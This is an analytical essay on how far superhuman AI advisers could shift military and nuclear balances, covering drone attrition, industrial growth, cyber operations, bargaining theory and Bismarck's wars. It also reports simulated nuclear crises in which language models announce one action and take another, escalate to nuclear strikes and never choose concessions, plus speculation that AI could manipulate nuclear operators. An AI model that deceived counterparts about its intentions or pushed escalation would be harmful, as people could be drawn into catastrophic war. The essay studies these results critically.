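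When losses are this high, the size of a drone force depends on the rate of supply. If factories deliver p drones a day and each lasts L days on average, the number in service settles at p × L. With 15,000 deliveries a day and an average life of four days, that is 60,000 drones. An adviser that doubled the average life, for example by choosing safer routes, would double the force, as would doubling production. But if an ally sent a single shipment of 60,000 extra drones, about 95% of them would be gone in twelve days. Weisiger similarly expects an army that relies on advanced AI to need a constant supply of new machines, because no system survives long against so much firepower.

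New weapons also become less effective as the enemy learns to counter them. According to Ukrainian data in RUSI's research, nearly 70% of American GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets in 2022. The share fell to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russia improved its jamming and air defence. Ukraine therefore often needed twelve or thirteen rockets per hit in 2025, up from one or two in 2022.

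The air war over Ukraine in 2026 moved faster. Russia increased its attacks with propeller-driven drones, and Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which can cost less than $2,000 each (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). By early summer, Ukraine had the advantage. Russia then switched to faster jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and more of them got through. In September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones. Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to captured documents that Zelensky cited (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

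Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for not foreseeing the jet drones. If an adviser had warned them in winter, they might have had interceptors ready by June. Faster invention is less clearly useful, because the enemy can invent faster too. Suppose a new weapon takes four months to produce in quantity, and the enemy needs six months after its first appearance to find a counter. The weapon then has two months at full strength. An adviser that designs it in a day brings those two months forward but doesn't lengthen them. If the enemy's adviser finds the counter in three months, the enemy can respond before the weapon is available in quantity.

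Countries also face different shortages. Horowitz and colleagues report that between $25 billion and $40 billion of Ukraine's weapons-making capacity is underused because nobody has paid for the orders. The United States has the money but lacks the factories. By June 2026 it had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones it had ordered under its main programme for cheap drones. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was replacing its missiles as fast as it fired them and had ordered more than 100,000 drones for the year, hoping to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). A more intelligent adviser would help each country most with a different problem, and a loan from an ally might help Ukraine more than the adviser would.

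### Intelligence that changes the limits

People invented trucks, factories and drones, and a much more capable intelligence could invent better ones. It might design a weapon that needs a tenth of the material, or reorganise a factory to double its output. It might also find flaws in the software an enemy depends on.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei names five things that can hold back superior intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He doesn't expect such intelligence to transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. But he also rejects the view that these limits make extra intelligence nearly useless, and he expects it to find ways around most of them over time. For example, a researcher who has to wait for slow animal experiments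 might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

His main evidence comes from biology. Biologists discovered the bacterial immune system CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He argues that hundreds of such discoveries may be possible once someone notices the right connection, and that AI systems could pursue many of them in parallel because they don't depend on one another. He guesses that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. But he strongly doubts that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

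Weapons have similar histories. Hobbyists were racing small drones with cameras years before armies used them in large numbers to attack tanks. Invention has also removed shortages of raw materials. Germany relied on Chilean nitrates for its explosives before the First World War, and the British blockade then cut off the supply. But the chemist Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 how to make ammonia with nitrogen from the air, and the first large plant had opened in 1913. Germany expanded production and kept making explosives until 1918, so an enemy plan that depended on it running out of nitrates would have failed.

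The most far-reaching version of the argument concerns the whole of industry. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could build more robots and factories without waiting for more people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces forecasts of this kind to an economic model in which output is proportional to capital, the stock of machines and buildings. If each dollar of capital produces A dollars a year, people invest a share s of that output, and a share δ of the capital wears out, then:

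growth rate = sA − δ

If each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year (A), a quarter of output is invested (s), and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ), industry grows about 3% a year. Suppose full automation raises A to 1 and a government at war invests half of all output. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and capital grows tenfold in about five years instead of seventy.

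The foundation's essay criticises the assumption that output keeps pace with capital indefinitely. Land, minerals and energy are harder to increase than capital. If such fixed inputs account for 10% of production, so that output rises with capital to the power of 0.9, tenfold growth takes about six years. If they account for 40%, it takes about nine, and growth eventually stops. Fixed inputs therefore strongly affect where growth ends, but they matter less in a rivalry that lasts a decade. It matters more whether automation could let factories repay their cost in a year.

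### From a design to a weapon in use

Building a factory also takes time. If every new factory in the example took a year to build, growth would fall from 45% to about 31% a year, and tenfold growth would take just over seven years instead of five.

Real factories have taken longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in April 1941, more than a year after the bomber's first flight. The first complete aircraft left the plant in September 1942, and Ford did not reach full output until 1944. A better planner could have saved some of that time, since frequent design changes and a shortage of housing for workers slowed the plant. But the plant would still have needed machine tools, concrete and thousands of trained people.

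The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had perhaps the greatest concentration of scientific talent ever assembled for a weapon. About 4% of its money went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium. This suggests that much cheaper and faster thinking might have shortened the project less than one would expect. The spending doesn't measure the value of the ideas, though, because the plants would have made nothing useful without them.

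Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that a new weapon requires battlefield observation, research, design, testing and manufacture before soldiers can use it. When intelligence becomes abundant, he argues, the scarce resources will be laboratories, test ranges, factories and combat data. He recommends building these up in advance, including factories that can switch quickly between designs. A state that did so could gain more from the same AI than a rival that had spent all its money on data centres.

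Testing may be hard to speed up, because a simulation contains only what its designers know. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for delay: developers have to wait for systems to fail in real conditions, and people may not want to be the ones who find the faults. Developers can test a drone costing a few hundred dollars until it has failed a thousand times in a month, but they can't do that with a submarine. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that superhuman AI researchers would invent methods that learn from as few examples as people need, or fewer, and that collecting those examples might take only months. Such methods would let AI learn a task sooner, but a new submarine would still need sea trials.

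AI itself depends on heavy industry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and skilled electricians among the limits on the AI race, along with as much as $9 trillion of investment over five years. Mineral supply is even slower to expand, since a new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. A state at war can divert power and materials from civilian uses much faster than it can create new supplies, but it can't divert the same supplies twice.

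Finally, armed forces have to adopt what the factories make. An experimental drone landed on an American aircraft carrier in 2013, but according to Charles Ferguson, the US Navy did not clear its first carrier-based drone for even small-scale production until May 2026. Little of that delay was due to physics. Ukraine, whose survival was at stake, adapted its drones in weeks. A superhuman adviser could tell a navy how to move faster, but admirals and legislators would still have to agree, and some of them would lose ships or budgets they value.

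### Cyber operations

Cyber operations, which break into computer systems to steal information or cause damage, have few of these physical limits. An attacker finds a flaw in a program by studying it, and can then copy an attack at almost no cost and send it anywhere in a fraction of a second. Better thinking is therefore most likely to have large and immediate military effects in cyber operations. Even Weisiger considers this the most plausible area for AI to outperform people significantly.

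Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the defender has a 95% chance of repairing each flaw first, the attacker has about a 92% chance of finding at least one way in. Raising the defender's chance to 99.9% cuts the attacker's to about 5%. A capable defensive AI could therefore greatly reduce the chance of a break-in, but only if the organisation installs its repairs. A power station may have to wait months to do so, until it can safely restart its control computers.

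Getting into a system is also only part of an attack. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to use every capability it had. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Russia's failure is weaker evidence about a superhuman attacker, which could prepare thousands of such attacks at once. There would then be far too few engineers to visit every site quickly.

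Governments also keep some critical systems disconnected from outside networks, a precaution called air gapping, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to get past it. But the Stuxnet program crossed the air gap at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, probably on a portable drive, and damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The attack took years to prepare and needed someone to carry the program inside, knowingly or not. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months.

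The clearest military use of hacking in Ukraine in 2026 is to gather information. Charles Ferguson writes that Ukraine finds targets almost in real time by combining satellite images and drone video with footage from hacked security cameras and mobile phones. Good hacking makes each drone more useful, so an AI that hacked every camera in Russia would make Ukraine's drone factories more valuable, but Ukraine would still need them.

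### Weeks, years and decades

Over a few weeks, a state has to fight with the ports, weapons and trained people it already has. An adviser can send supplies to better places, choose better targets and rewrite the software in equipment already at the front. New factories hardly matter in that time, because even an industry growing at 45% a year would expand by only about 5% during a campaign as short as that of 1940.

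Over a few years, production can change the balance completely. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, without AI, though its industry started with a lot of idle capacity. With AI, the date at which a state starts to automate could matter a great deal. If two states have equally large industries, one could automate three years before the other, whose industry doesn't grow in the meantime. If the first state's industry grows at 3% a year, about today's rate, it will be about 10% larger when the second begins. If it grows at 45% a year, it will be about three times as large, and it will keep that ratio for as long as both grow at the same rate.

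Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen, which he applies to a state as little as three years behind, therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI can expand industry and improve weapons. A fourfold lead in materiel would be formidable under either of Lanchester's laws, but no large economy has ever grown by 45% a year for several years.

Amodei's expectation that intelligence will find ways around most limits is most convincing over decades, because a state then has time to open mines, rebuild its power grid and train a new generation of officers. But rivals have the same decades to buy, copy or steal what the leading state invents. And a government that expects to fall hopelessly behind within five years may threaten or start a war while it still has forces that the leading state fears.

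## Threats and bargaining between nuclear powers

A government that can't win a war can still threaten to start one that both sides would lose. Theorists of nuclear strategy compare such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives invented points for each result:

| | Driver B swerves | Driver B drives straight |
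|---|---|---|
| Driver A swerves | Both 0 | A −1, B +1 |
| Driver A drives straight | A +1, B −1 | Both −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. Suppose B pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, a trick the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in the 1960s. B can no longer turn, so A can either swerve and lose one point or crash and lose ten. A cleverer driver in A's place might see this sooner but would still have to swerve. As Kahn noted, the trick fails if A isn't looking, or throws out A's own wheel at the same moment.

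Predicting well can even hurt a player in this game. If everyone knows that A always foresees B's choice and makes the best reply, B can safely drive straight, because A will swerve. The game theorist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. A state known to have a superhuman adviser might face bolder rivals for the same reason, unless it committed itself first.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government can strengthen a threat by giving up its freedom to back down. For example, the small Western garrison in Cold War Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. But an attack would have killed American soldiers, making it very hard for a president to do nothing.

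A leader with an AI adviser still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but a state that let a machine decide when to launch them would give up that control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. However, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

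Schelling also explained how a government can make a nuclear threat even when nobody believes it would start a nuclear war on purpose. It can put forces on alert or send ships into disputed waters, which raises the risk that a war starts by accident. The crisis then becomes a contest over how much risk each side will bear. Suppose a state would lose V by giving way and W in a nuclear war. If standing firm leads to war with probability r and otherwise succeeds, the expected loss is rW, so the state should stand firm only while r is below V/W.

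If nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for a state as losing a disputed island, the state should accept up to a 1% risk of war to keep the island. A rival that cares five times as much about the island can accept 5%. If both know this, the first state should give way at once, even if its adviser is far better. Better battle plans don't raise its limit unless they make nuclear war less terrible. An adviser could still help by identifying which disputes the rival cares about more, so that the state can avoid those and stand firm in others.

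### How much a state can gain by bargaining

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments sometimes fail to find one. Suppose two states dispute a territory. The first has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting.

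If one state has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory in a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10% of the territory, then war is worth on average 60 − 10 = 50% of the territory to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30% to the second. Any split that gives the first state between 50% and 70% is therefore better for both than fighting. In general, if the first state's chance of winning is p and the damage is a to the first state and b to the second, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

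When both sides know the odds of winning a war, negotiating skill can only improve a state's share within the range of deals that both prefer to war. With the same army, a poor negotiator might get 50% of the territory and a perfect one 70%. To get more, the state has to change the odds, the costs of war or what its rival believes about them.

If an adviser finds a plan that raises the first state's chance of winning to 80%, the range of acceptable deals moves up to between 70% and 90%, but only if the rival believes the new estimate. A rival that still thinks the chance is 60% will concede at most 70%, which is now the least the first state will accept. If the plan raised the chance to 85%, the first state would insist on at least 75%, and no deal would be possible. Peace requires the two sides' estimates to differ by no more than their combined costs of war, here 20 points.

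A state that gains a military advantage from an AI adviser can't convince its rival just by saying so, because every government would like to seem stronger than it is. Describing the plan in detail would be more convincing but might ruin it. In 1973, Egypt could not have won concessions over the Suez Canal by showing Israel the water pumps it planned to use to breach the sand wall there, because Israel would have prepared for them. A state can parade a new missile and still use it later, but much of what a strategic adviser produces works only while it stays secret. A rival that doesn't know about the advantage may refuse to make concessions, and the result may be war.

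Something similar happened in 1904, when Japan and Russia were negotiating over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's army leaders thought they had about an even chance of winning if they struck quickly, while Russia's leaders expected to win easily. Japan couldn't correct them without giving away its surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. It attacked in February, and Russia learned how strong Japan was by losing the war. According to the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, a common theme of later research is that the two sides must learn about each other before they can agree on terms, and that fighting may be part of how they learn because each has incentives to mislead the other.

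Good advisers could also prevent wars. If both governments had advisers that estimated the odds of winning well from the same public evidence, the two governments' estimates might move closer together. Narrowing the disagreement from 30 points to 10 would make possible a deal that saves the 20% of the territory's value that a war would destroy.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two states dispute a revenue of $100 million a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all the remaining revenue. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning now but only 20% from next year, when its rival's AI comes into use. War costs each side a tenth of the remaining revenue. Fighting now is worth $400 million − $100 million = $300 million to the weaker state. If it waits, its rival could give it the whole first year's $100 million.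 After that, fighting would be worth only 10% of the remaining revenue to the weaker state, so the rival could demand the other 90%, leaving it $10 million a year for nine years. Peace would therefore bring it only $190 million. The rival could promise more, but nobody could make it keep the promise once its AI was working.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to such a shift with sabotage. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states damage the AI projects of a rival that bids for AI dominance, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state could therefore be sabotaged for developing a superhuman adviser before the adviser was in use.

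### What a surviving nuclear force prevents

In Fearon's model, the odds of winning hardly matter when both sides have nuclear weapons. If war would harm each side by ten times the value of what they are disputing, both are better off with any split than with fighting, whether the first state's chance of winning is 60% or 99%. Which side gives way then depends on resolve.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called this the "balance of nerves". He pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are limits to how far the United States can push Russia. When a nuclear-armed government cares enough about something, such as its territory or its own survival, it can always threaten steps that might lead to nuclear war.

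This limit lasts only while enough of the weaker side's weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three broad ways to remove that ability: destroying all the weapons first, cutting the communications that control them, or building defences that stop them. Each would have to work almost perfectly. If a rival has 60 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 55% chance of destroying all 60. At 99.9% each, that chance rises to 94%, which still leaves about a 6% chance of nuclear retaliation. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because a general breakthrough might expose every launcher and one overlooked fault might spare dozens.

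In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggests that powerful AI might find hidden nuclear forces, manipulate the people who operate them or interfere with the systems that warn of an attack. He also thinks a state might use surveillance and propaganda to take over another so gradually that a nuclear response never seemed justified. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker might bet that a government wouldn't use them against a swarm of drones. Amodei accepts that all this may prove impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

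Weisiger had already answered this kind of argument in November 2025. He wrote that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and launching them is easier than defending against them. Since a single successful strike could do intolerable damage, he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear power. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect targets to respond with decoys and better concealment. They note that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War. But an attacker would have to find all of the target's nuclear weapons at once, and one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

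A leader would also have to trust the adviser. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A long record of correct election forecasts would offer little reassurance, because nobody could fully test the claim without starting a war.

These replies are most convincing if AI advances slowly enough for rivals to adapt. Weisiger's comparison of hiding and finding describes today's technology, and Amodei worries that AI could reverse it. Lalwani concedes that a very rapid advance could change the calculation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI might make a disarming first strike possible. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons give a state time to build more resilient forces, but that a state without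 comparable AI won't build them fast enough.

Even a state that really could disarm a rival would find it hard to use that ability in bargaining. If it announced the ability, the rival would hide its weapons better or build more, and if it kept the ability secret, the rival would have no reason to concede. A rival that merely suspected the ability existed might put its forces on hair-trigger alert, or fire first for fear of losing them. Beliefs about AI can therefore be dangerous even when they are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk states will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

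Superior strategy can still win a great deal in conflicts that stay below the nuclear threshold. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India recaptured most of the posts but kept its forces from crossing the line, and American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to withdraw from the rest. Weisiger also doubts that a nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

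### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne published a test of how language models handle such confrontations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded discussions among President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

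Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions sometimes went further than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

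Some scenarios had a deadline, and results against other models changed greatly with it:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually did what it announced. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, just as a driver in a game of chicken can keep going straight against someone who always swerves. Having more nuclear weapons didn't help GPT-5.2, because its opponents didn't expect it to use them. Claude mostly did what it announced when little was at stake, but in nuclear confrontations it usually went further than it had said it would.

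GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline. In one such game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it announced, and predicted a conventional attack. In another game with a deadline, Gemini noted that such empty threats might hide a real strike, but just before GPT-5.2 attacked, it still predicted only a threat.

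Chance alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's change. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed. Deadlines also make a late attack unusually attractive because the opponent has little or no time to retaliate before the game stops, whereas a real war has no final turn that rules out retaliation.

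At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's lesser actions. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Eight of the 30 options offered a concession, from a minor gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return to their starting positions, which they did in about 7% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

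The rules may explain much of this. A side that escalated less than its opponent lost territory, and it got no credit for lives saved. Refusing to concede was therefore often sensible, so the result is weak evidence about what the models would advise when a compromise could benefit both sides.

Payne's study also included only games between AI models, so it can't show whether experienced diplomats would have done better under the same rules. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, so the study's win rates are now mainly of historical interest.

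### Comparisons with people

Researchers first noticed such escalation in much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the changes were unpredictable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and nuclear attacks were rare, and that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve later models in 2025.

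In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues make a milder claim, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. These models are now obsolete too, but the study is still valuable because it used experts.

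Two larger studies from 2026 tested newer models but did not repeat the comparison with experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that graduate students had received in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what guessing would have produced with three to six options per decision.

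All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, though their explanations still emphasised cooperation and stability. The students also escalated, and ranked roughly in the middle of the models. A model that chose differently from the students wasn't necessarily wrong, since another group of students might also have chosen differently, and nobody knows which choices were best.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, individual models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time. On average, the models recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when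 advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

GPT-5.2 was in both this study and Payne's, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. A long game gives a model many more chances to use them. If each side had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, at least one side would use them in 55% of twenty-turn games. Payne's rules also rewarded escalation, whereas the multiple-choice questions in this study didn't reward any answer. How a model behaves in a crisis therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

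The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one. If a model does so 20% of the time, five attempts will produce at least one such recommendation 67% of the time. Human staffs disagree among themselves too, but Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for testing whether they disagree less than the models do.

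### Whether winning is the right test

Under Payne's rules, every game had a winner, including those with an all-out nuclear attack. A government would judge these outcomes very differently. Suppose one adviser wins 65% of crises, loses 25% and ends the other 10% in nuclear war. A second wins 40%, ends 0.1% in nuclear war and loses the rest. The first adviser ranks higher on wins alone, but if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a nuclear war as −100, it averages −9.6 and the second averages −0.3.

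In one of Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other for 40 turns over the credibility of an alliance. One side slowly lost territory, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. The rules counted this as a defeat for one side, but for the people of both countries it would have been one of the best results in the tournament. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh.

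States also want several things at once. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, list security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home, and argue that defining success is partly a political act. They favor testing AI on limited tasks, having people combine the results, and rewarding systems that make trade-offs and uncertainty clear. For example, examiners could give an adviser the record of a past negotiation and check whether it found what each side could give up without losing much. That would measure part of the work well, but it wouldn't show whether the adviser could handle a whole crisis.

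Avoiding war can't be the only test either. An adviser that always recommended giving way would never cause a nuclear war, but rivals would soon exploit it, as they did GPT-5.2. A good adviser has to recommend concessions when they are worth making and otherwise recommend standing firm.

In October 1962, Kennedy combined threats with concessions. He blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. He also promised publicly not to invade, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The American missiles in Turkey were already close to obsolete, so the United States lost little by giving them up. An adviser that had learned from Payne's game, where concessions lost territory, would have had little reason to suggest this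 trade.

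## Turning military success into political results

Winning battles gives a government bargaining power, but someone still has to decide what to ask for and when to stop. Otto von Bismarck made these decisions unusually well between 1864 and 1871, so his wars are the best historical case for judging what a "virtual Bismarck" might add.

### Bismarck's three wars

In November 1863, Denmark adopted a constitution that tied the duchy of Schleswig closely to the Danish kingdom, breaking a promise it had given Prussia and Austria a decade earlier. German nationalists wanted to turn Schleswig and neighbouring Holstein into a new German state. Bismarck instead presented the war of 1864 as a defence of existing treaties, so Britain and Russia had little reason to help Denmark, and Austria joined as Prussia's ally. The two victors held the duchies jointly, which gave Bismarck many opportunities to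 quarrel with Austria.

In April 1866, Bismarck signed an alliance with Italy that would lapse unless war began within three months. Austria therefore had to keep an army in the south. Napoleon III of France stayed neutral, expecting a long war in which both sides would need his favour. Prussia won the decisive battle, at Königgrätz, on 3 July. King Wilhelm wanted to press on and take Austrian territory, but Bismarck argued that France might step in and that Prussia would need Austria later. The crown prince helped him persuade the king. Prussia annexed several north German states but took nothing from Austria's own lands. Austria stayed out of Prussia's next war and became Germany's ally in 1879.

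That next war began with a quarrel over the Spanish throne, for which a relative of Wilhelm's was a candidate. France objected, and in July 1870 the candidate withdrew. The French government then overreached by demanding a promise that he would never stand again. Wilhelm politely declined. Bismarck shortened the telegram reporting this so that it read like a snub, and released it to the press. France declared war within a week and looked like the aggressor. The south German states honoured their alliances with Prussia, and no great power helped France.

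Others built the army that won these wars for Bismarck. In 1866, Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, brought his troops to the front on five railway lines, while Austria had one. In 1870, the Germans had nearly half a million men on the frontier within three weeks, about twice as many as the French. A less able minister with the same army might still have beaten Austria, but France might have threatened the Rhine in the meantime.

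Bismarck was also lucky. In May 1866, a student in Berlin fired five shots at him at close range and barely hurt him. Historians also chose him as an example because he won. If forty statesmen each fought three wars with even odds of winning each, about five would win all three by chance. Bismarck's letters and memoranda are better evidence of skill than his record, because they show him weighing several courses and keeping a way out of each.

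Bismarck's weakest settlement was with France. Fighting continued for nearly five months after the Germans captured Napoleon III, because the new French government refused to give up land. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine anyway, and France stayed hostile. Bismarck then spent two decades keeping France without allies. Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890 and let a secret treaty with Russia lapse the same year. By 1894 France and Russia were allies, and in 1914 Germany fought both. An AI adviser wouldn't grow old, but a new leader could switch it off as easily as Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck.

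### How much one leader changes

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured leaders' effects on economic growth without picking famous winners. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they compared growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. The timing of such deaths usually has little to do with how the country is doing. Growth changed by more than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy 25% larger after fifteen years than it would otherwise have been. They found this effect in autocracies but no clear effect in democracies.

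Replacing a leader changes temperament, appointments and honesty as well as the quality of decisions, so giving the same leader better advice would probably change less. The contrast between autocracies and democracies also suggests that very good advice matters most where one person is free to act on it. But this evidence is about economic growth, not war, and even autocrats can't order a rival government to give in.

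Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares 59 assassinations of national leaders with more than 200 attempts that failed, often by luck. Killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy 13 percentage points more likely, so most such killings did not cause one. The effects on war were weaker and mixed, with some evidence that a leader's assassination escalated small conflicts and shortened intense ones.

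### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme, American and Israeli aircraft killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck targets across the country. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day.

This pace relied heavily on AI. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

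Claude's role is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Claude with Maven to rank targets by strategic importance and turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but helped find points of interest for intelligence officers.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also reports a benefit besides help with choosing targets: the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days.

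Whether the war succeeded depends on which aims one counts. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, written about five months into the war, describes official military aims that political leaders kept enlarging:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaken Iran's missile forces and navy | Heavy damage, but Iran was still attacking ships in December |
| End the nuclear programme | In August, nobody outside Iran could verify where much of the enriched uranium was |
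| Change the regime (suggested by political leaders) | Khamenei's son succeeded him and is at least as hardline |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (a later aim) | Still contested in December, though open before the war |

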